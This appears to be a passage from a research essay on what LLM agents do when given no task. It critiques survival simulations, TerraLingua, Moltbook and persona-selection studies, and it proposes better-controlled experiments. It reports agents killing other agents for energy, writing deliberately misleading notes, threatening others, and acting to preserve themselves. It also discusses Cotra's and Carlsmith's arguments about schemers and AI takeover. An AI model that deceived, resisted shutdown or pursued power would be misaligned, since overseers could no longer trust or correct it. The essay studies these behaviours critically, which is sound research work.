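| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away, which shortened its own life. In many trials, the two agents searched for energy together until both starved. Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the usual prompt.

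The paper's percentages and spreads fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's rate probably fell from five attacks in six trials to one. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. The evidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker still, and the paper's text describes the opposite of what its table shows.

GPT-4o attacked less when an extra sentence in the prompt described the setting as a game. Masumori and Ikegami argue that this is because its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. On this view, the agent has less reason to kill in a game because death there doesn't matter. But the rules about energy and death were the same in both versions, and the usual prompt already described a grid of coordinates with numbered agents. The extra sentence may have made the model more likely to produce a story in which players cooperate.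 A more informative test would change the consequences and leave the description alone. For example, the researchers could tell some agents that they would restart after dying and tell others that they would not.

The prompt contains many details that suggest a story about survival. In it, agents without energy "die" and an agent can "attack and kill" others. Each agent sees a list of its descendants and its age in "steps survived", and has to describe its "thoughts and feelings". The reply form has a line for naming a victim. Masumori and Ikegami reported similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack" alone, so the word "kill" probably isn't the cause. But the rest of the prompt still presented the situation as life or death. One agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." This may be the real reason for the attack, or just what a character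 in such a story would be likely to write.

A control could make energy worthless, as in the devaluation experiments with animals, by keeping the energy counter but telling the agents that nothing happens when it reaches zero. If the agents kept attacking, they would be following the familiar pattern of a survival game. If they stopped, their earlier attacks would have been a response to the threat of death, though the experiment still wouldn't show whether they wanted to live for some further purpose.

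The study's evidence of retreat comes from agents with a task. Masumori and Ikegami told them to fetch a treasure from the north within 20 steps. On a safe route, every model except GPT-4o-mini complied in all trials. When poison lay in the way and the prompt warned that stepping on it meant dying soon, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in a third of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83.3%, and the other three models complied every time. GPT-4o averaged 11 sideways or backward moves near the poison, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.1.

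Turning back doesn't necessarily mean that an agent valued survival above the task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure. It wasn't clear from the warning whether the agent would live long enough to reach the treasure. The three models that always complied advanced about 6.7 squares north on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, perhaps because they died on the way. If so, the agents that turned back may have judged the instructions impossible to carry out. Masumori and Ikegami describe their results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but say it remains unclear whether the models had formed real goals or were matching patterns.

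### Three versions of TerraLingua

The experiments in *TerraLingua* (March 2026) come closer to separating survival behaviour from the wording that suggests it. Twenty agents start on a 50 × 50 grid with 50 units of energy each, and lose one unit per step. They die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps. They can eat, reproduce, give energy to others or take it from them, and leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to read and edit. All the agents use the same model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

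The default prompt tells the agents they are free to choose their own goals, and that they can "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight" or do anything else they like. The researchers compared this with a prompt without this text and another that described the agents as "driven by a desire to create and innovate". They ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

| End of the prompt | Average time until the population died out or the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
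|---|---|---|
| "No set goal", with a list of possible goals | 1,671 steps | 5.31 |
| No motivational text | 1,590 steps | 2.33 |
| Creative instruction | 108 steps | 9.62 |

Leaving out the list of goals hardly changed how long the populations lasted. Since no agent lives beyond 100 steps, a population that lasts 1,590 steps needs at least 16 generations. The agents must therefore have kept eating and reproducing without a sentence suggesting that they survive or compete. This is the best evidence from these two simulations of survival behaviour without a suggested motive.

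The rest of the prompt still pointed towards survival. It called the agent an "autonomous living being", explained what would kill it and offered reproduction as an action. It also gave each agent personality scores, including one for fertility, whose upper end the researchers define as a "strong reproductive drive". A separate condition removed the personality scores but kept the list of goals, and no condition removed both.

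A population can also last a long time without its members having a drive to survive. If most agents ignore reproduction but a few reproduce often, nearly all the living agents will descend from those few after several generations. In *TerraLingua*, offspring inherit their parent's scores with small random changes, so this selection could raise the average fertility score. Researchers could test for a drive in individual agents by removing the offspring action from the first generation and measuring whether those agents still looked for food.

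The creative instruction had a much larger effect. Agents wrote many artifacts but neglected food and hardly reproduced, and the populations died out after about one lifetime. According to Omohundro's argument, an agent that wanted to create should have eaten, because a longer life would give it more time to create. It had less reason to reproduce, since reproduction used energy it could have lived on. The neglect of food suggests that the agents followed the prompt's emphasis without working out what a creative goal required. But they ran on a fairly small model and may not have planned well enough to see that eating would help them create, so agents with a stronger model might behave differently.

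Some agents did try to influence others. One left a note warning that there was little food in the south, and wrote in its reasoning that the note was meant to mislead the others and keep its own path clear. Late in one run, an agent left a note ordering every agent to report to a certain square and threatening "decisive action" against those that refused. Agents replied with manifestos urging others to "seek their own goals and collaborate freely", which is close to the wording of the default prompt. The agents' personality scores may also have contributed to the orders, because one score measured dominance, with the upper end defined as "assertive, controlling, leader-like". The researchers had added this score partly to offset language models' usual cooperative habits.

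Even so, hostile acts were rare in every condition, and agents often shared energy. The conflict did not clearly come from a lack of food. Agents with plentiful food were more aggressive than those in the default condition, where food was scarce, but they also remembered 20 steps instead of one, so food may not explain the difference. The most aggressive agents were in a condition where nobody could see the artifacts, which suggests that shared notes helped agents cooperate. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour from their logs, so all these comparisons depend on those labels.

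### What Szeider's agents didn't ask for

Szeider reports that no agent in his 18 free-running sessions asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue past the end of its session. The absence of such behaviour is interesting because the agents didn't face starvation and weren't given a list of survival strategies to choose from. But they also had very little opportunity for it, since they had only a memory and a way to message the operator. They couldn't copy themselves, acquire computing power or change how long the program ran.

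The agents could have asked the operator for more, though. A tool for running code would have helped the o3 agent test its ant-inspired algorithm, but the agent never requested one. This is fairly good evidence that its project didn't lead it to seek resources, at least in the way Omohundro's argument would predict. Some of the agents that experimented on themselves even deliberately stopped using tools to study the effects.

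The lack of attempts to outlast the session is much weaker evidence. The agents were told in the system prompt that the program would call them again after every response and that their memories would persist, but not that the run would stop after ten cycles. So an agent that wanted to continue had no reason to think it needed to act. Even the Claude Opus agent that ended by reflecting on finiteness didn't ask for more time.

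Eighteen sessions may also be too few to reveal uncommon behaviour. If 15% of runs like these led to a request for more capabilities, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 18 independent runs. Since these runs weren't fully independent, the true rate could be higher for some models, particularly ones Szeider didn't test.

A stronger experiment would put resources within reach without drawing attention to them. For instance, an agent might find a configuration file that sets when its session ends, and an unused computing allowance it is permitted to use. The prompt would not mention survival. If the agent edited the file to extend its session, the researchers could remove the file's effect and see whether the agent tried to extend the session another way. They would also need a comparison in which the file controlled something irrelevant, since coding agents often edit settings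 just because they are there.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, found that some models occasionally schemed even when the prompt gave them no particular goal, although these tests gave them ordinary work to do. The 2026 intrusions by AI laboratories' agents also happened during assigned work or tests, so they don't directly show what an agent seeks when it has no task.

### Why Moltbook is weak evidence

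Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon had far more participants than any laboratory experiment. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how agents there appeared to found a religion, declare humanity obsolete and plan a private language. This isn't clear evidence that agents seek influence when left alone, because Moltbook's own instructions, the agents' owners and people posting through agents' accounts all contributed to what appeared there.

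Most agents reached Moltbook through OpenClaw, a program that runs on an owner's computer and wakes the agent at intervals. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook told agents to download its checklist every 30 minutes and follow its steps, which included reading the feed and possibly commenting or posting. The agents therefore had a recurring task, even if nobody had chosen a topic for them. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist after 1 March, daily posts halved. Agents ignored suggestions, such as to upvote good posts, until these became steps in the checklist.

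Owners also wrote files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), though some owners probably specified less than others. One configuration in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gives the agent "FULL autonomy" but also includes instructions to take positions, start conversations and "Take initiative; better to engage than stay silent". If an agent with this configuration sought attention, it would be following its instructions, even if it appeared independent.

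Humans could also write the posts themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users taking part in the interactions, but anyone with an agent's access key could post under its name. Li cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, found that several widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that weren't on Moltbook.

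Li tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person might prompt it at any time. He measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 hours, has a CoV of 0.3. Li treats values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1 and 29.9% were in between. Li could not trace any of six widely reported themes, including the religion, the anti-human manifestos and the promotion of cryptocurrencies, to an account that posted at clearly regular intervals.

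These figures are rough, because an automatic agent can also post irregularly. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The CoV of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). With p = 0.22, this gives 0.88, which matches the account behind the first anti-human post Li found. Long interruptions can raise the CoV further. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours in early February, and an agent with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours would have a CoV of about 1.5. This method would class that agent as human-influenced even if it was perfectly regular apart from the outage. The method can also miss human influence, since an owner can write an agent's opinions once and let it repeat them on schedule.

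Li uses the same interruption to check his method. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total before it to 0.06% afterwards, which he takes as a sign that they depended on human effort. However, he contradicts himself about which accounts came back first when Moltbook returned. He says in one place that irregular accounts did, because owners had to log their agents in again, and in another that regular ones did, because they needed no manual help. The fall in anti-human posts is consistent with human involvement, but it could also reflect a change in which agents came back, or the end of a passing fashion.

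The agents' ordinary behaviour shows little sign that they wanted influence either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of agents that started a discussion never returned to it. An agent that wanted followers would presumably check whether anyone had answered. But most of these agents kept no memory between sessions, and they tended to do only what the checklist told them, so even an agent that wanted influence might not have returned.

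## Which part of training do these behaviours come from?

Prompts, notes and checklists explain much of what agents do without a task. But different models behave differently under the same prompt, so part of the cause must be in the models themselves. That part could come from training to predict text, training to play the character of an assistant, or reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing a program until its tests pass.

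The second and third kinds of training overlap, because developers also use reinforcement learning to shape the assistant's manner. But persona training rewards replies that a helpful, honest assistant would write, while task training rewards a result, largely regardless of what sort of character produced it.

| Source | Expected behaviour with no task | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
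| Text prediction | Continues the kind of document the prompt resembles | Two base models that learned from different text, with the same later training |
| Persona training | Does what the assistant character would do with free time | One base model trained to play different characters, with no task rewards |
| Task training | Starts on whatever resembles a trained task, or pursues an aim those tasks shared | One model with and without task training, and the same amount of training overall |

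Tice and colleagues, cited in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), tried something close to the first comparison. They changed how often descriptions of AI systems appeared in the text a model learned to predict. The later assistant behaved worse when the text included more descriptions of badly behaved systems, and better with more descriptions of well-behaved ones. To study idle behaviour in the same way, researchers could add stories about machines that rest when nobody needs them, then see whether the finished assistant rests more.

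### How long tasks could leave a lasting goal

The main argument for expecting more than habits is about training on many long, difficult tasks. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes an imaginary model called Alex. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers, and is finally trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, games, software, business advice and other tasks. A model can master one narrow kind of task by memorising routines, but Cotra argues that this becomes impractical when the tasks are varied and the standard is high. Training then favours skills that work across tasks, including making long plans in unfamiliar situations. Once people can no longer follow what Alex is doing, taking control would help it achieve almost any aim, whether reward or something else.

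Cotra assumes that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training keeps working at larger scales, and that the company takes only basic safety precautions. She describes the exact story as very unlikely but expects its conclusion to hold in more realistic versions. The argument gives a good reason to expect an ability to plan, but a weaker basis for predicting what the plans would be for. Alex, the model in the story, always has a task, so applying the argument to an agent that acts without one takes a further step.

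That step depends on whether training rewards different aims differently. Suppose an agent earns a reward if a program works at the end of a two-hour episode. An agent that aims only to make this program work by then earns the same reward as one that aims to make programs work in general, but only the second has a reason to repair an old program once the request is gone. Training could separate the two by including episodes in which improving some other program takes time and loses reward. The broader aim would then be a disadvantage, unless the agent understood the situation and held back until training was over.

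*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes agents that seek reward only within the current episode from schemers, whose goals extend beyond it. If seizing control would take at least six months and episodes are shorter than that, the first kind of agent gains nothing by trying. Carlsmith warns that longer episodes weaken this limit. It could also fail in odd ways, for example if an agent came to care that nobody ever edited its recorded reward and so had a reason to guard the database indefinitely.

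These agents should behave differently from each other when nobody assigns a task. An agent that seeks reward within the episode has no reason to act if it believes nobody is scoring it. If it suspects a hidden score, it may guess what a judge would like and start an impressive project. An agent with a longer-term goal could use the free time to pursue it.

Carlsmith discusses a test of this kind, which would give a model a secure cluster of computers to use as it likes, but he doubts it would reliably expose a schemer. The schemer might want something the computers can't provide, or might expect to get more of what it wants later by continuing to look harmless. So if a model can reason this way, its inactivity is only weak evidence that it has no lasting goal.

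### The case for habits

If Turner is right that reward mostly produces habits, a trained agent could still make long plans, but only when something in its surroundings triggered them. His disagreement with Cotra is largely about whether training on a wide range of tasks produces one aim that serves them all or a large collection of routines.

Another possibility lies between these two. If every training task starts with an instruction, the clearest thing the tasks have in common is that the agent should follow it. An agent that learned this general rule could work for days on an assignment and still have nothing to do without one. Some agents in Kozachek and Srivastava's folders wrote that they needed an instruction, which fits this description well.

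The behavioral selection model puts habits and goals into one framework. According to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, training keeps the patterns of thought whose actions cause training to keep them. Three kinds of pattern would do well:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something close to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want to be selected because it gives them power to use for some other goal.
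- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as pleasing the user or making a program pass its tests by writing in the expected answers.

All three can behave identically in training, so a developer can't tell from a good training record which pattern an agent has. With no task, a kludge should behave much as Turner's habits would, because each of its aims fits the situations in which that aim was rewarded. A fitness-seeker should look for signs of what its developers want to see.

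The same post concedes that the model leaves out reflection. Oliver Habryka had objected that an AI system's own deliberation may change its motives, and the post accepts that deliberation might even be their main cause. It also predicts that motives will change during use as systems gain better memory and more contact with each other. An agent left alone for weeks with a notebook could therefore develop an aim that no stage of training gave it, and comparing models at the end of training would miss that aim.

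### The case for a character

Under the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. An agent without a task should therefore do whatever it predicts the assistant would do. Some of the assistant's traits come from stories. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal.

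It is unclear how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and Marks and colleagues describe several positions. On the "shoggoth" view, the network has its own aims and uses the assistant character as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and any aims belong to the character. On the intermediate "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters. It perhaps chooses whichever one keeps a user talking, even if none of the characters has that aim. A router shaped by task training might keep choosing characters who find jobs to do. Marks and colleagues think such a mechanism might stop working in settings very unlike training, in which case it would resemble a habit more than a standing drive.

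They give two reasons to expect the character to explain most of the behaviour. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the model already has, and reusing a character is an easy way for a network to satisfy its training. The evidence for the first is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Goal-directed behaviour also does not always need a character. Networks that start with random parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate.

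Marks and colleagues therefore think that much more post-training could produce aims outside any character. They have the impression that the persona model didn't become less accurate in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they give no measurement. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *the persona selection model* points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which large amounts of reinforcement learning distort the existing persona. That would make persona and task training hard to separate, because the result would still look like a character.

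Other replies point to gaps in the evidence. *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* objects that most research on personas describes how models behave in ordinary conditions, but researchers need evidence that separates competing explanations. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* concludes that the effect of each of three methods for making models safer depends partly on how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains.

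### One model before and after post-training

Marks and colleagues also compared a base model with its post-trained version. They wrote a user message offering one of two tasks, depending on an imaginary coin flip, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

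A habit of writing "heads" could explain that result, so the researchers also swapped which side of the coin led to which task. They paired each of five tasks that the model had tended to choose in earlier tests with each of five that it had tended to avoid, and ran each pair both ways round, for 50 versions in total. The post-trained model strongly favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

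So post-training left a preference that affected the text even when the model was predicting someone else's words. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the same model before and after post-training, but it treats post-training as a single step, so it can't distinguish persona training from task training. The preference may also be narrower than it looks. Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when the researchers gave it an unfinished list of instructions for making anthrax, although nothing marked the text as a conversation. A trained tendency to steer away from dangerous text would produce both results. A test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model usually prefers, would show whether the effect extends beyond dangerous text.

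In most other text outside a conversation, Marks and colleagues found little difference between post-trained and base models. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook file and completed the file. They take this as evidence against a strong shoggoth view, since an agent with its own goals should show some sign of them in any format. But a notebook file may not give such an agent anything useful to do.

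### OLMo at successive checkpoints

The open model family OLMo allows a finer comparison because researchers can run its checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at intervals during training. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, aryaj repeated the 30-turn conversations, using two copies of the same checkpoint each time. OLMo's post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference training then makes preferred replies more probable than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning comes last.

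After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the copies repeated lists of what an assistant is for, followed by longer and longer chains of postscripts offering help. By step 6,000, each of the five conversations had settled into an exact loop of two messages. After preference training, the copies wrote programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Early in reinforcement learning they discussed physics, gene editing and the vampire squid, but by step 2,300 four of the five conversations had become short, meditative lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am."

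The checkpoints of one OLMo version share a base model, so text prediction alone can't explain these changes. Most of the later checkpoints' conversations ended in waiting. A growing drive to complete tasks should have led them to start more projects, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have produced one. The trend may not be stable, since the released models talked about varied subjects and had no single characteristic ending.

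The compression figures in the comments on that post, which are higher for more repetitive conversations, are some evidence against aryaj's idea that the loops are the base model resurfacing. If it were, further fine-tuning should have made the conversations less repetitive. In the smaller OLMo 3 model, they compressed 22-fold after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, 39-fold after 10,000 and 57-fold after 30,000, then 46-fold after 43,000. The phrases they repeated also came from the assistant's usual offers of help. But the figures don't cover OLMo's base model, which would be the obvious comparison.

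A single comparison of these figures can be unreliable. Four sets of conversations labelled as coming from the same checkpoint of the larger model compressed 17-, 24-, 43- and 54-fold, though aryaj may have changed some settings between them. That range is wider than most of the differences between stages. The conversations after preference training and after reinforcement learning compressed 15- to 17-fold, so they were probably less repetitive than most of those after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning made no clear difference beyond that of preference training.

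Each stage of training starts from the result of the previous one, so a change during reinforcement learning might also depend on the earlier preference training, or simply on the extra training. The copies also had no tools and no way to leave. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to add reinforcement learning on tasks to a model and then observe the model when it has tools but no task and is free to stop. One may exist, particularly inside an AI company.

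### Why comparing companies isn't enough

Szeider found differences between companies' models, and so did Ko and Geiping. These differences are good evidence that how a developer builds and trains a model matters, but the models differ in several ways at once. GPT-5 and o3 may have built projects because OpenAI rewarded them for completing tasks. OpenAI might also have given its assistant a more businesslike character, or trained its base models on more code. Any of these could explain the projects, and finding the same pattern in more OpenAI models wouldn't show which one does, since those models may share all three.

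Comparisons within one company can have the same problem. The Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models on the simulated island differed in size and version as well as in training. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a better pair because they share a base model, so text prediction can't explain why R1 was less repetitive in Kellogg's ten-hour test. But their post-training may have differed in both the example replies and the reinforcement learning.

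### The missing experiment

A better experiment would start with one open base model, such as OLMo 3, and train it in several ways. Every copy would first learn how to call tools and how to end a session, from examples with as little personality as possible. Otherwise, the base model might fail to write a valid command, and its inactivity would be uninformative. The researchers would then create these branches:

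- no further training
- a character that enjoys its own projects
- a character that is content to wait
- reinforcement learning on software tasks that take minutes
- the same amount of reinforcement learning on software tasks that take hours
- the waiting character, followed by the long tasks.

Another copy would work on the long tasks but receive its rewards at random, as a control for the amount of training.

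*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned some copies of a model towards a target behaviour and others against it before reinforcement learning. The target was an exact quotation, which made up 20% of the first group's fine-tuning examples. The rest were random film dialogue. Researchers could add a similar step here by making self-started projects common in one copy and rare in another, then training both on the same assigned tasks. If both then started projects equally often, that would suggest that task training sets the rate. If the gap remained, the earlier training would still matter.

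All branches would use the same scaffold, without notes or continuation prompts. The researchers would tell the agent in a short prompt, with varied wording, that there is no task and that it is free to leave. In half the sessions the agent would find a folder of half-finished software, much like its training tasks, and in the other half an unfamiliar simulated world with new objects and commands. The researchers would record how often each branch keeps working and what it tries to achieve.

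| View | In the software folder | In the unfamiliar world |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | All branches follow the wording of the prompt | The same |
| Persona | The project-loving character works and the waiting one leaves | The same |
| Trained habits | Task-trained branches finish the software | They mostly leave |
| A goal that outlasts tasks | The long-task branch works towards one kind of outcome | It finds another way to that kind of outcome |

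A mixed result is quite likely, and the branches would allow researchers to measure it. Let y be the percentage of sessions in which a branch keeps working, with subscripts 0 for no further training, P for the waiting character, T for long tasks and PT for both. The interaction is:

I = (y_PT − y_P) − (y_T − y_0)

Suppose the model works in 10% of sessions with no further training, 5% after training on the waiting character alone, and 30% after training on long tasks alone. If the rate in the combined branch is 25%, then I = (25 − 5) − (30 − 10) = 0, so task training adds 20 points with or without the character. If the rate is 65%, I is 40 points, because task training adds 60 points to a model that already has the character and only 20 to one that doesn't. One might expect this larger effect if task training distorts personas.

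The researchers would also need several separately trained copies of each branch. Suppose agents keep working in about 40% of sessions, and copies of the same branch typically differ from their average by 15 percentage points. With five copies per branch and 50 sessions per copy, the standard error of the difference between two branches would be about 10 points. Running ten times as many sessions per copy would barely reduce it, but using fifty copies per branch with five sessions each would halve it without adding sessions.

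The results of such an experiment would apply mainly to models of the size it used. If the long-task branch left as soon as it could, Cotra's argument would remain largely untested, because it concerns a model that can do scientific research on its own. A company could get closer to that case by running the same sessions on checkpoints of its strongest model from before and after task training. That would be much cheaper than training new branches, but, as with OLMo, it couldn't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the extra training.
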